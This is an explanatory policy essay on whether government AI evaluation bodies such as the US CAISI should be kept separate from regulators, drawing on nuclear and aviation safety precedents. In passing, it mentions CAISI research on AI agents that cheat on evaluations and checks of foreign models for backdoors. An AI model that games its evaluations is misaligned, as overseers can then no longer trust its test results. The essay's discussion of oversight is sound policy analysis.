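# Separating research, assessment and enforcement in government AI evaluation bodies

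## What government AI evaluation bodies do

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models and reports what it finds. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical units inside government with a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

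The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement agency. CAISI can test a model before the public sees it, but it cannot stop a company from selling that model. People disagree about whether this is a sensible division of labour or a weakness. Defining research, assessment and enforcement separately makes the disagreement easier to follow.

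### One model, from test design to sale

The *research function* is to develop knowledge and measurement methods, without judging a particular company's product. The *assessment function* is to apply a method to a particular model and report the finding. The *enforcement function* is to use legal power to require, forbid, license or punish. A body that holds this power under statute is a *regulator*.

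Suppose a company has trained a new model, Heron, and officials worry that criminals could use it to break into computer networks. Before anyone can judge how serious the risk is, researchers need a way to measure hacking skill. They build a practice network with weaknesses in it, then decide how much time and computing power each attempt gets and what counts as a successful break-in. They also have to check that a high score reflects hacking skill and not a shortcut, such as finding the answers online. NIST has advised evaluators to state explicitly the statistical model they use to analyse their results. All of this work is research, and the researchers could complete and publish it without knowing about Heron.

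Assessment starts when testers get access to Heron and run it on the practice network. Suppose it takes over the network in 12 of 20 attempts, while the best earlier model managed 3. This is still a factual finding, but it is now about a named product, and the company has reasons to dispute it. The company might object that the testers had an unfinished version, that they switched off safeguards ordinary customers would face, or that the practice network had no defenders watching it. A flaw in the method that harmed no one in particular in a research paper can now cost the company money.

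Someone then decides whether the company may sell Heron. The score of 12 out of 20 is not enough to decide this, because the decision-maker must also judge how much hacking skill is too much, whether Heron would help defenders more than attackers, and whether rivals already sell something as capable. They also need legal authority, and the company will usually expect notice, a chance to reply and a route of appeal. Good testers may have opinions on all of this, but their skill at measurement gives them no special standing to make the decision.

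Assessment is harder to separate from enforcement when the consequence of a test result is fixed in advance. Araujo and colleagues attributed part of the appeal of evaluations to the idea that passing or failing should lead to predefined actions. If a law barred any model that succeeds in more than half of its attempts, the testers who reported 12 successes out of 20 for Heron would in practice have barred it, even though another office signed the order.

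### Where voluntary standards fit

NIST also helps to write standards, which are shared rules for how to do something. A standard relevant to Heron might recommend that developers use a certain method to test hacking skill before release, and hold back any model that scores above a certain level until its safeguards have improved. Writing such a standard goes further than research because it sets out what companies should do, but it is not enforcement because companies can ignore the standard without breaking the law.

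Araujo and colleagues likewise treat standards work as more prescriptive than research, and they split it into two stages. In *development*, experts identify good practice and write it down. In *setting*, organisations turn the guidelines into actionable and often enforceable rules. They judged that draft guidance published by the American body in 2024, on managing the misuse of powerful models, bordered on policy recommendation. The draft covered how to define risk thresholds and how to guard against model theft.

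Other institutions mostly determine how binding a voluntary NIST standard is. If a legislature copies the standard into a statute, or a government buyer writes it into a contract, some companies have to comply even though NIST has taken no further action.

### CAISI's origin and names

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2023 the Biden administration negotiated a deal in which leading AI companies would voluntarily let the government test their newest models before release, and it needed somebody to design and run the tests. The Commerce Department created the institute that November at President Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Reich (2025) recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, so the team relied on "couch change" from the department's budget.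 Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked there from April 2024 to January 2025 on loan from the university, at no cost to the government.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, as part of the Trump administration's turn from AI safety towards innovation. It stayed inside NIST. Its name changed again in autumn 2026, and its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. President Trump had told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. "CAISI" below means the body under any of its names.

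CAISI's leadership also changed quickly. In April 2026 the administration reportedly pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed news of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

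### What CAISI does

NIST lists six tasks for CAISI, in almost the same words as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 renaming. The right-hand column below classifies each task by function.

| Task | Function |
|---|---|
| Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Research and standard-setting |
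| Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security | Assessment |
| Evaluate American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Assessment |
| Look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Assessment |
| Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations | Research and assessment |
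| Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help secure American dominance of international standards | Advocacy |

None of the six is enforcement. The last one would have a testing body argue for a position, which is not research or assessment either.

CAISI has recently done both research and assessment. Its research includes work on AI agents that cheat on evaluations and draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its users. It has asked for public comment on the draft practices until February 2027. Its assessments have covered Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

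Those two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To evaluate an unreleased American model, CAISI needs the developer's consent. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed one by March 2025, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements continue in updated form.

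NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines the arrangement. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do, not just how well its refusals hold up. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The stated aims include "voluntary product improvements", meaning that CAISI can tell a developer about a weakness and the developer decides how to respond.

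Reich thought voluntary testing suited the companies well. They could say that someone else had assessed their models, and an outside test might offer them some protection if a disaster later led to claims against them. Araujo and colleagues add that a company that turns down a voluntary request from a government may face a compulsory one later. Reich also worried about how outsiders would interpret the arrangement. The staff were "always at pains" to explain that they were not a safety certification agency, because they ran a narrow range of tests on specific risks and did not assess a model's ordinary uses.

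### Staff and money

CAISI is small compared with its UK counterpart. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the US institute in 2024. The newsletter Federal Budget IQ reported that the explanatory statement accompanying NIST's fiscal year 2026 funding set aside up to $10 million for CAISI. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The same article puts the UK body's funding at almost six times that total and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) counts only the yearly $10 million and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK body's.

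The larger figures sometimes cited cover all of NIST's work on AI. That work has $56 million and 93 positions in 2026, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and the administration asked Congress to raise this to $73 million and 127 positions. Nearly all the extra money would go to CAISI, bringing its budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations.

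### What "non-regulatory" means

CAISI cannot license AI products, fine the companies that make them, order products off the market or delay a release, and more money would not change that. Its parent agency, NIST, is also non-regulatory. NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, develops methods for measuring consistently with them, and publishes guidance. If a developer refused to hand over a model, or released one after a worrying test result, CAISI could only tell other people in government. Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that no statute sets out its responsibilities.

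ABC News compared CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. CAISI also runs tests, on AI models, but has no power to prescribe standards. Lutnick presented this as a virtue in May 2025, saying that people want to know whether someone has checked a model, "and we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

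NIST is non-regulatory and CAISI's testers have no enforcement power, but other parts of the Commerce Department do. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, and the 2025 announcement named it among the offices with which CAISI would regularly work. In 2026, the government used the department's export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

Britain made the same basic choice as the US. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper for what is now the AI Security Institute, states that the institute "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for release decisions. By contrast, the European Union's AI Office, launched in early 2024, evaluates general-purpose models and also helps to enforce a binding law, the AI Act. Araujo and colleagues found that it was the only body of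 this kind explicitly connected to a regulatory process.

### Mission creep

A body that starts with a narrow job may gradually extend its work or influence beyond its founding purpose, which is called *mission creep*. The term covers at least three different things, and a safeguard against one may not address the others.

Mission creep is easiest to see when a body takes on new tasks, because anyone can compare its old and new task lists. Reich described the 2024 institute as having three lines of work: advancing the science of AI safety, developing and running tests, and spreading good practice at home and abroad. CAISI's 2025 list adds judging the state of international competition and resisting foreign regulation. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, may lead to a bigger expansion. It would have CAISI license and oversee private auditors of AI developers, though this would not be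 mission creep if Congress openly voted for it.

Old tasks can also take on new consequences, which is much harder to see because CAISI's budget and task list may not change. Heron's result of 12 out of 20 might at first go to the developer in a private note. Later, a government buyer might ask for it before signing a contract, and later still an official might cite it as grounds for keeping the model off the market. The testers have done the same work each time, and they cannot prevent these new uses by being modest about their role. CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government procures AI. In that setting, a test that began as technical feedback could influence which developer wins a government contract.

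Finally, a body's purpose can change while its tasks stay the same. A body that exists to warn the government about dangerous models will test different models and publicise different results from one that exists to help domestic companies sell. In the 2025 announcement, Lutnick said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", whereas the institute's original aim was to test for national security dangers. So far, the stated purpose has changed more clearly than the testing. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer in July 2026 that it was continuing the model testing and research it had done since the Biden years.

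## The arguments for and against separating evaluators from regulators

A person can want strict laws on advanced AI and still think that the officials who test models should not enforce those laws. Supporters of separating the two jobs argue that companies would reveal more, tests could improve faster, one office would not hold too much power, and outsiders would be more likely to believe the results. Critics reply that an evaluator without enforcement power may lack both access and influence. The US has faced the problems of both arrangements in nuclear power and transport safety, though neither field closely resembles AI testing.

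### What companies tell a tester who cannot punish them

A developer knows more about its model than outsiders can learn in a few weeks of testing. The engineers who built Heron, the imaginary model that can break into networks, may know which safeguards fail under pressure and which internal tests went badly. Testers who hear about these faults can look in the right places. But if an official can block the release, an engineer who mentions a half-understood fault gives that official a reason to do so. The company's lawyers will probably tell the engineers to answer only what they are asked. An official who can only write a report is less of a threat, so the company shares more, and the government learns more about Heron than it would through a regulator.

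CAISI's record fits this account. Developers have given it unreleased models, often with the safeguards reduced. However, no American regulator has asked for the same access, so the record doesn't show how much companies would have withheld from one. According to Reich, the companies wanted an outside assessment to point to and some legal protection. Those motives have little to do with CAISI's weakness, since a regulator's test would serve both purposes at least as well.

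Separating testers from regulators encourages companies to be candid only if there are also limits on what the testers may pass on or how others may use it. If CAISI's testers pass their notes to the export-control office elsewhere in the Commerce Department, Heron's lawyers will be as cautious with the testers as they would be with that office.

A regulator could compel developers to hand over things it knows to ask for, such as a copy of the model or a set of test logs, but compulsion works less well for doubts that an engineer has never written down. The argument that separation encourages candour is therefore strong for volunteered information and fairly weak for access to the model itself, which a law could require.

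### Methods that change faster than rules

AI tests go out of date quickly. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early in President Trump's second term, noted that people commonly described frontier evaluations as in crisis because the best models beat them so soon. To replace a test named in a regulation, the regulator usually has to propose the change, take comments and perhaps defend the new version in court. An evaluator whose methods aren't binding can drop a test as soon as it stops being informative.

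The essay also argued that better measurement would improve regulation. In its hypothetical example, a hospital's chief technology officer wants to buy an AI system to update health records. The state's guidance amounts to an instruction to do a good job and write a report about it, but neither the hospital nor the regulator knows what a good job is, so the hospital's safest response is to write a very long report. The essay cited an estimate that such compliance adds 5–17% to the cost of corporate AI use in the European Union. An evaluator with no regulatory powers could develop tests based on real tasks, and regulators could then write rules with measurable requirements.

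These two benefits conflict. Once a regulator writes a test into a rule, changing the test means changing the law, and companies start preparing their models for it. A legislature could instead require companies to pass "the current test published by CAISI". That would keep the method up to date, but CAISI could then alter companies' legal duties by editing a document, without the notice and right of appeal that normally come with regulation. Separation protects methods while researchers are still developing them, but it does not settle what should happen when a regulator wants to adopt one.

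### Power over releases

In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering having several agencies review AI models before public release. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, objected that this would give every future administration a means of political pressure. A company earns nothing from a model before its release, so officials who control the release can ask for concessions. They might first ask for proof that the model will not help build cyber weapons, but a later administration might ask why the model's answers conflict with federal policy.

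Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services in 2023. Loesel says the registry started as a light requirement that applied after deployment, but turned into licensing when regulators began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. Loesel would rather have companies keep giving CAISI their models voluntarily, a few weeks before release.

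This is an argument against any government veto, since a separate licensing office could extract the same concessions as a combined one. Separation adds a narrower protection. An official who wants to hold Heron back for political reasons must either get a worrying finding from people in another organisation or act without one. Outsiders may notice the missing evidence, provided the evaluator publishes its findings and its staff can disagree with the official without losing their jobs.

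One CAISI director was removed after four days, which suggests that its staff have little protection from politicians. Reich argued that democracies need public scientific bodies somewhat insulated from partisan politics, and offered the Federal Reserve as an example. But the Federal Reserve also supervises banks and can penalise them, so a government can shield experts from politicians without separating assessment from enforcement. Separating them does not guarantee that protection either, since CAISI has no enforcement power and its staff still have little of it.

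The government can also intervene in release decisions without a formal veto. In June 2026 it used export controls to restrict models, although Congress had not designed that power for approving AI releases.

### Who gains from a finding

Outsiders usually cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model because they do not have access to it. They have to decide whether to trust the tester, and they can reasonably ask what the tester stood to gain. A regulator can gain from either result. An alarming score would support a request for more money and wider powers, while a reassuring score would spare the regulator embarrassment if it had already approved the model. A separate evaluator that makes no release decisions has no earlier approval to defend.

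In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft manufacturers. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug came off the side of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB found that four critical bolts were already missing when the airline received the aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), the Board attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also listed the FAA's ineffective enforcement surveillance as a contributing cause, a finding that investigators employed by the FAA would have had to make against their own employer.

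Removing an evaluator's enforcement power removes only one source of bias. The evaluator may still gain from alarming findings, which attract funding, or from mild ones, which keep companies cooperative. If it also has to promote the domestic industry, readers have reason to doubt any comparison in which the domestic product wins. CAISI is in this position because it evaluates Chinese models and advocates for American interests abroad. The credibility argument therefore supports separating evaluators from promoters at least as much as it supports separating them from regulators.

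### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to put nuclear technology under civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the commission, which also ran the weapons programme, to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. These two jobs were hard to combine because the commissioners who wanted companies to build reactors also decided whether each reactor was safe enough to build.

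The conflict became visible in 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build an experimental type of reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's own advisory committee on reactor safety reported that it lacked enough information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and withheld the report from the public. In 1957, Congress responded by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though the accident did not release significant radiation.

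In 1961, the commission tried to separate the two jobs internally. It put the licensing staff under a director of regulation who reported to the commissioners, not to the manager of the operating programmes. But the same commissioners still oversaw both jobs, and the reactor-development side still controlled most of the money for safety research. This became a serious problem once utilities began ordering much larger reactors. The licensing staff needed experiments on whether emergency cooling would stop an overheated core from melting, but the development side gave priority to a new type of reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the commission's own laboratories voiced doubts about its cooling standards.

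The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Weapons work and the development of energy technology went to another new agency, which Congress folded into the Department of Energy in 1977.

Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion but left assessment and enforcement together, so this is not a precedent for splitting evaluators from regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both examines reactor designs and decides whether to license them. Congress gave the commission its own research office so that it would not have to rely on those promoting nuclear power for evidence. A similar body for AI would build the practice network, test Heron on it and decide whether to allow Heron's release.

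CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer reported in July 2026 that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because that mission could conflict with ensuring safety. Moving it might not solve the problem. The Department of Energy, for example, inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

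The split did not settle how strict nuclear regulation should be. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. More recent critics have argued instead that a regulator with no stake in new reactors has little reason to approve them. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

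The comparison with AI has other weaknesses. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the leading laboratories and had developed much of the technology itself, so Congress could divide the country's nuclear experts between two agencies. But most of the people who best understand frontier AI models work for the companies that build them. Nuclear plants already needed a federal licence in 1974, whereas American AI models do not need one, so there is no licensing office to separate CAISI from.

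### Expertise, and where to find it

The licensing staff's trouble with safety research illustrates a general objection to separation. A regulator that cannot run tests has to rely on someone else's account of them. If Heron's maker claims that CAISI's practice network was unrealistic, a regulator with no technical staff cannot judge who is right. It may defer to the evaluator, which then effectively makes the decision, or to the company, which has more people and a strong interest in the outcome.

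One reply is that checking a result takes fewer people than producing one. The regulator's staff would need to know why the testers switched off Heron's safeguards, and perhaps to repeat a few of the 20 attempts, but they would not need to build the network. This seems right for a single disputed test, but it is less convincing if the regulator has to judge dozens of models and several kinds of risk, because it would need specialists in each.

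Specialists in AI evaluation are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with 80–150 technical staff, at an estimated cost of $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, several times CAISI's current budget. The government would have to compete with AI companies for these staff. If it divided them between an evaluator and a regulator, both might have too few to do good work.

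Equipment raises the same problem. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals the weights has in effect stolen the model. The proposal cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for the testing, which is very few by industry standards. But the processors would need protection against attacks by foreign governments, which existing data centres and AI labs do not provide. Running two such facilities instead of one would cost more and give thieves a second target.

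Regulators and evaluators can make separate decisions while sharing laboratories. A regulator could commission tests from CAISI and keep a small staff to question the results. The Federation of American Scientists would put evaluation, emergency response and research in distinct directorates under one leadership. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1961 reorganisation suggests a limit to this approach. Two functions can share machines and even testers, but if they also share leaders and a research budget, one may deprive the other of resources.

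### Depending on consent

An evaluator with no legal powers can test only what companies agree to hand over. A company has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result, which is also when the government most needs the test. Reich said that, to the best of his knowledge, no company had withdrawn from the voluntary framework by the time he left in January 2025, despite the coming change of administration. That is somewhat reassuring, but companies had less reason to fear the consequences of a test then than after the restrictions of June 2026.

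The need for consent can also affect what the evaluator writes. Testers who hope to receive Heron's successor next year have a reason to describe Heron's faults gently, or to put them in a private note instead of a public report. Even honest testers could understate the faults through small choices about wording, timing and which tests to run.

Enforcement power does not make a body fully independent of industry, because regulators also rely on companies for information and some of their staff hope to work in the industry later. But a regulator can usually insist on seeing the evidence, which CAISI cannot. A legislature could give CAISI that right without giving it any power over releases or any power to punish companies for what the evidence reveals.

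The Federation of American Scientists leans in this direction. It wants the White House to study whether the government needs new authority to require access to models for safety tests, oversee large-scale computing, or subpoena evidence after AI incidents. It models the subpoena power on the NTSB's.

Access to models would not guarantee an evaluator influence over government decisions. CAISI tested at least one of the Anthropic models that the government restricted in June 2026, but Transformer concluded that its work had little effect on the decision. The same article contrasts CAISI with the UK's AI Security Institute, which also has no direct regulatory powers but feeds into regulation and works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic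 published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

An evaluator can have influence without the power to give orders, as the British institute does. It is unclear why the institute has this influence, because it has far more money and staff than CAISI and better connections. Influence that depends on personal connections can disappear when an adviser leaves or a new prime minister takes office. US law gives the NTSB more durable influence by requiring the regulator to respond to its recommendations.

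### The National Transportation Safety Board

In 1926 Congress gave the Commerce Department the job of investigating aircraft accidents. In 1967 it set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as an independent agency within the new Department of Transportation, and in 1974 it passed a law removing the Board from the department. The department regulates transport and operates parts of the system, so an accident may expose its own failures. Congress reasoned that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

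The 1974 law, which took effect the following April, set out how the Board would be independent. No more than three of its five members could belong to the same party. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Board had to send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other official could require advance approval of its testimony. The Board could ask the department to investigate some accidents on its behalf, but not those in which someone alleged that the federal government was at fault.

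The NTSB has strong legal powers to gather evidence. It can issue subpoenas, enter accident sites and inspect records, and courts can enforce its demands. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, a person who knowingly hides part of a crashed civil aircraft without authority faces up to ten years in prison. But the NTSB cannot order an airline to change its procedures or a manufacturer to redesign a part. It explains in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment".

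Besides investigating, the Board hears appeals from pilots, mechanics and airlines when the FAA suspends or revokes their certificates, and it received 284 such cases in 2025. It can overturn the FAA's enforcement decisions but cannot write the rules behind them. The Board is independent because it is separate from the regulator, even though it has more than one function.

No part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report may be used, as evidence or otherwise, in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident. The rule predates the Board and was already in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. It lets investigators state a probable cause without deciding who owes the victims money, and it lets companies help investigators without the report being used against them in a damages suit.

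Courts apply the rule to indirect uses too. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a Washington State case, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology Company*, in which a judge threw out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The judge did so despite the argument that factual information from an investigation is admissible.

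The bar is narrow. The FAA can still act on a report, and travellers can still avoid an airline after reading one. A similar rule for CAISI would stop Heron's customers from using a test report to win damages, but the government could still use the report to restrict Heron.

When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the U.S. Code requires a formal written response within 90 days saying whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary must propose a timetable for anything the department adopts and give detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The Board must publish both the recommendation and the response. For recommendations on airline operations, the secretary must also report refusals and missed deadlines to Congress each year. The department's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to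 30 days for recommendations that the Board marks as urgent.

The department can still refuse, but an official must put the reason on the public record, where journalists can find it after a later crash. This makes the Board harder to ignore. Manufacturers and airlines have no such duty under this law, though the Board asks them to reply.

### How often the Board gets its way

The Board has issued more than 15,700 recommendations since 1967. By its own count, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed, a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone. The figure somewhat overstates the Board's influence because it leaves out recommendations that are still open, the Board itself decides whether a response was good enough, and some recipients would have made the change anyway after a fatal accident.

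Federal agencies appear harder to persuade than other recipients. In 2025, the Board closed 43 recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies, 36 of them (84%) acceptably. It closed 82 to all other recipients, 77 of them (94%) acceptably. The table covers the federal agencies, and its last column counts recommendations still open at the end of the year after a response the Board found unacceptable.

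| Agency | Closed acceptably in 2025 | Closed unacceptably in 2025 | Open, response unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other transportation offices | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

One year's closures are too few to rank the agencies, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* web page gives lower totals for 2025 than its annual report. But a longer record shows a similar pattern for the FAA. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined the 1,396 recommendations the NTSB had sent the FAA since 2000. For nearly a quarter of them, the NTSB had either closed the recommendation as unacceptable or replaced it with a new one after a later crash.

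The speed of response to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommendations varies widely. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That March, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on separating helicopters from planes there, and the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. The NTSB's final report in early 2026 made 50 recommendations. Six months later, the agency's chair complained that Congress had begun its August recess without passing a final bill on them. The NTSB usually tracks a recommendation for several years before closing it.

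### Where the aviation comparison fails

The Board investigates events that have already happened. Nobody disputes that the door plug came off, and investigators can look for the bolts. CAISI mostly tries to predict what people could do with a model. Heron's maker can accept that the model took over the practice network in 12 of 20 attempts and still deny that it could take over a real company's network while defenders were watching. A crash also creates public pressure to act, which a test score rarely does.

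The Board also has far more experience. It has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967, whereas CAISI has done dozens of evaluations. Aviation investigators can compare a new failure with decades of similar ones, but AI testers often have to invent a test and interpret its first results at the same time. They also work with classified information and trade secrets, so they may be unable to publish as much of their evidence as the Board does.

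To copy the duty to answer recommendations, Congress would first have to decide who must answer them. The Board sends most of its aviation recommendations to the FAA, which can write binding rules for the whole industry. No federal agency has such general authority over frontier models, so CAISI would have no obvious regulator to receive a recommendation about Heron. Congress could give the duty to the Commerce Secretary, who oversees export controls, or to whichever agency proposes to restrict a model.

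The deadlines would have to be shorter too. An airliner may fly for decades, so a safety improvement that takes three years can still protect most of its passengers. Heron might go on sale two weeks after CAISI finishes testing it, and a better model might replace it within months. Even the 30-day deadline for replying to urgent recommendations would then fall after the release.

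## How a test result acquires consequences without enforcement power

CAISI cannot keep Heron off the market, but its finding that Heron took over the practice network in 12 of 20 attempts could still lead the developer to lose a government contract or a lawsuit. Some losses would be formal, because a law or contract already tied them to CAISI's findings. Others would be *de facto consequences*, practical restrictions or penalties that follow from a finding although no law ties them to it.

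A finding can affect the developer in six ways. A law or contract may refer to it, or government buyers may ask for it. Another agency may act on it under its own powers. Courts and insurers may use it to judge whether the developer was careful, and customers and investors may react to the news. Officials may also obtain the developer's nominally voluntary cooperation by hinting at any of these.

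### Laws and contracts that refer to an evaluator's work

Suppose a state forbids hospitals to buy any model that CAISI has found able to take over a computer network. If CAISI later publishes that finding about a new model, Heron, hospitals must stop buying it, and no official has to consider whether the ban is wise. The legislature can repeal the law, or limit it in advance with exemptions and an expiry date. CAISI's testers can prevent the ban only by doing their job worse, either withholding the finding or understating it.

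The existing laws described here refer to NIST guidance rather than to findings about particular products. This is gentler because every company can read and follow guidance, whereas a finding singles out one company. But NIST's record shows how guidance it calls voluntary can become compulsory.

In February 2014, NIST issued its Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of computer attacks. More than 3,000 people had taken part in the workshops and webinars that shaped it. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Frequently Asked Questions* told organisations that using the framework was voluntary and that they should adapt it to their needs. That December, Congress passed a law supporting NIST's work on voluntary cybersecurity standards. Under the U.S. Code's *No regulatory authority* provision, the law gives no federal, state, tribal or local agency the power to regulate.

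Executive Order 13800, which President Trump signed on 11 May 2017 (Congressional Research Service 2017), then required each federal agency head to use the framework "or any successor document" to manage cybersecurity risk. The order gave NIST no new power. The 2014 disclaimer did not prevent this requirement, because the president was relying on existing authority over federal agencies. Private companies remained free to ignore the framework, as NIST continued to point out. But because the order covered successor documents, NIST could now change what agencies had to do by publishing a new version.

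Once a guide is compulsory, someone has to check whether people follow it, and the agency that wrote it is an obvious choice. In 2017, Republicans on the House Science Committee introduced a bill to have NIST audit federal agencies' cybersecurity. The Heritage Foundation's *NIST Is a Standard-Setting Agency, Not a Regulator* objected that NIST had never done a cybersecurity audit, and that inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office already did such work. The bill did not become law.

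States have used NIST's guidance to protect companies as well as to bind them. Ohio passed the first such law on data security in 2018. It gives a company sued over a data breach a defence if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, according to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*. The National Law Review lists similar defences in Connecticut, Iowa, Oklahoma, Oregon, Utah and, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, Texas.

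Colorado tried to do the same for AI. Its 2024 AI act gave companies a defence if they took steps to find and correct their own violations and complied with a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that companies using AI for important decisions about consumers could also point to the NIST framework as evidence of reasonable care.

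No company got to use the Colorado defence, because the legislature delayed the act's main duties until 30 June 2026 and the governor signed its repeal on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not mention NIST. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies will miss the old defences less than they might expect, because the new duties are clearer.

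Texas has had a narrow protection in force since January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a court may not find a company liable under the state's AI law if the company discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework) or another recognised framework. Following a framework is not enough by itself, and a company that discovers its violation through testing has a defence without following one. The protection matters most for violations that a court considers impossible to cure, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

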